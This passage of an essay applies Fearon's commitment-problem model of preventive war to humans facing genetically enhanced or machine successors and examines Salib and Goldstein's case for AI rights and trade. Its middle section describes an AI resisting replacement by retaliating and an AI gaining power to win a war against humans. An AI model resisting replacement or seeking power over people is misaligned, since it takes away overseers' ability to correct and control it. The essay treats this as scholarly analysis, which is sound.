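War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. A side that is growing stronger could offer concessions now and promise more later to avoid being attacked while it is weak, so its growing strength alone does not explain war. But it may have no reason to keep its promise once it is strong.

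Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1. The unenhanced would win a war today with probability 0.6 but a later war with probability only 0.1, and either war would do damage worth 0.2 to each side.

| | War now | War later |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the unenhanced | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Value to the successors | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The successors could later get 0.7 by fighting, so they would then concede at most 0.3 to avoid a war. The unenhanced can get 0.4 by fighting now, so they attack, even though an equal split would give each side 0.5, which is better for both than war now. The successors would promise an equal split today, but the unenhanced know that the successors would later gain by breaking the promise. The unenhanced might even end up with less than 0.3, or nothing, because by then they would lose by fighting.

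In general, the unenhanced attack if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*₁ + *c*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their chances of winning now and later, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of war. In the example, their chance falls by 0.5 and the costs add up to 0.4.

Fearon derives a condition of the same form for surprise attacks. Two gunslingers would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Peace cannot hold if striking first, rather than second, improves a side's chances of winning by more than the combined harm war would do to both sides. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces both kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

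The example probably overstates the appeal of war, because it treats victory as final. The winners would have to stop everyone from developing the technology again, and knowledge usually survives a war. Suppose victory lasts with probability *r* and is otherwise worth nothing. War is then worth 0.6*r* − 0.2, which is more than 0.3 only if *r* is above five sixths. The unenhanced would also have to act together, although each country would prefer that another do the fighting.

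War can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Before Japan and Russia fought in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better information about both armies, but Fearon explains that it could not have used this to win concessions. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away the Japanese plan. Successors would have the same difficulty. They might put their chance of winning today at 90% and demand at least 0.7, while the unenhanced put their own chance at 60% and demand at least 0.4, so no division could satisfy both.

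### What might hold the peace

Slow change would help, because the successors could keep the peace by making concessions each year. Suppose the benefits in dispute arrive every year, and people give the coming year 5% of the weight they give the whole future. Each year the successors concede just enough that the other side does as well by waiting as by fighting. The table shows how much of the first year's benefits the successors must give up.

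| Time for the unenhanced side's chance to fall from 0.6 to 0.1 | Share of the first year's benefits the successors must concede |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 135%, which is impossible |
| 16 years | 99% |
| 25 years | 78% |
| 50 years | 59% |
| 100 years | 50% |

If the fall takes less than about sixteen years, the successors could not give enough in the first year even if they gave everything they could. Genetic enhancement would almost certainly be slower than that, because the children would first have to grow up. The small steps Hughes expects in human enhancement would therefore also make a preventive war less likely. Machines could shift the balance in a few years, so fear is more dangerous in their case.

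Families that included both enhanced and unenhanced people would also help. In the first example, the unenhanced would accept 0.3 rather than fight if they valued a gain to the successors at more than a fifth of an equal gain to themselves. Parents usually care about their children much more than that. But family ties do not always prevent war. Several of Mary Todd Lincoln's brothers and half-brothers served the Confederacy while her husband led the Union. De Garis expects Cyborgs in daily life to alarm the Terrans further, partly because Terrans would be horrified to see their own children become artilects. And few people would have a machine successor in the family.

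The successors could also give up some of their future power. If the unenhanced kept a 0.2 chance of winning later, the successors would concede up to 0.4 to avoid war, and the unenhanced would no longer gain by attacking. Giving the unenhanced control of the power stations might be enough to preserve that chance. Giving them a fleet of modern warplanes might make matters worse, because the planes would be most useful immediately and obsolete within a few years. They would raise the unenhanced side's chance of winning now by more than its chance later, giving it a stronger reason to attack.

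Inspection could stop the shift from starting. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a result by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If everyone can see a military investment before it adds to a state's strength, a state that would be attacked for investing won't invest. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they could easily miss a better way of training the software inside. The successors' strength might also come from medical or commercial research that nobody meant as a military investment and few people would want to give up.

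### Giving machines something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses another model to argue that trade could keep the peace between humans and AIs whose goals conflict with theirs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would get more if neither attacked than if both did.

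Present law encourages this conflict because it treats an AI as its company's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and an AI that expects replacement has a reason to resist. The company benefits from the replacement, but the AI's retaliation could harm everyone. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, since it already expects to be shut down.

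A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. People would lose something whenever they honoured it, so the AI would expect them to stop. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. The rights to own property and to sue would protect what the AI earned.

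Some evidence from human conflicts supports the argument. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers before they went to war in 1914.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the chance that trade will end, and expect that discounting future gains would only require more trades. This is too generous, because if each trade has a chance *d* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With a higher *d*, no number of trades is enough. Peace can survive a yearly risk of about 20% that the relationship will end if the two sides trade every day, but only about 3% if they trade once a week. Mutual attack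 also remains a stable outcome in the model, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. Rights would therefore have to give each side reason to believe that the other meant to keep trading.

The main objection to giving AIs rights is that an AI with savings could buy computers, weapons and political influence, and become strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to very weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones. For those in between, war is almost certain in their model without rights, so rights can only delay or prevent it. They concede that a delay could make the war worse if the AI used the time to become unbeatable.

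The first example shows how large the gains from trade would have to be to prevent an attack. Suppose that trade raises the peaceful total from 1 to 1.1, while a war would still be fought over 1. The successors can then concede 0.4, and the unenhanced have no reason to attack. If rights also cut the unenhanced side's later chance of winning to zero, the total has to reach 1.2. If, in addition, the successors would lose nothing in a later war, it has to reach 1.4. The extra value must come from trading with people, since the successors would still have any growth they could produce by themselves after winning a war. The argument is therefore strongest early on, while human work and property are still worth a lot to machines.

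Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight or spend money on weapons or political influence, and they would have to record how they used their computers. The fine for a violation would depend on how much it helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. People could also prepare to wreck the production of advanced chips if they were losing a war. In the first example, raising the successors' cost of war from 0.2 to 0.3 would remove the reason for attacking. But an emergency system that might go off by accident would itself be dangerous.

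They would rather grant the rights too early than too late. They expect that if an AI tried to seize power and failed, people would unite and take the rights away. People could do this more easily if they did not already depend on AIs for water and medicine.

### Would a ban be safer?

A ban that worked would prevent the shift in power. Much of the law for a ban on heritable editing already exists. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) reports that laws and regulations in more than fifty nations required restraint. Twenty-nine of those nations had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty from 1997. Its Article 13 allows changes to the genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to alter descendants. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has used spending laws since 2015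 to stop the drug regulator from considering trials, which is weaker than a criminal ban.

No worldwide treaty binds the remaining countries. France and Germany proposed a treaty against human cloning, but in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The countries mostly agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but they disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration. A treaty against enhancement would be harder to negotiate because governments disagree about where treatment ends and enhancement begins.

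Bans can also miss techniques that lawmakers did not foresee. Annas and colleagues describe how British lawmakers believed a 1990 act prohibited cloning. The act defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that the act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed a new law within about two weeks, and a higher court later overturned the ruling. Other countries banned the creation of genetically identical people, but those laws might not cover cloning, because a clone usually has a little DNA from the egg donor that differs from that of the person cloned.

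The biotechnology writer Gregory Stock argues that a treaty would be unenforceable, because every country would gain by breaking it and capturing the market. This is a serious objection if enhancement works well. There would also be secret clinics, because doctors who wanted only the fee would keep quiet. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls despite national guidelines against it, and the world found out in 2018 mainly because he wanted the credit.

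Even a ban that some people evaded could prevent a large shift in power, though. If it cut enhanced births from 100,000 a year to 1,000, after twenty-five years there would be 25,000 enhanced people instead of 2.5 million, and most would still be children. But nobody would know the true number, and frightened people might imagine a far larger one. The children would also have to hide that they were enhanced. According to the treaty's preamble, altered people might lose their human rights. A ban would make this more likely unless it punished only the clinics and guaranteed the children full citizenship.

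For machines, a single leak could be enough, because anyone who obtained a program could copy it. But developers now need enormous data centres to train the most capable systems, and these are much easier to find than a fertility clinic. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on dangerous AIs might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political, strategic and practical barriers to it. Countries could reassure each other by inspecting one another's data centres. A country that bombed a rival's data centres to enforce a ban would start the preventive war that the ban was meant to avoid. In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans also want only to stop the machines, and war begins when they try to do so.
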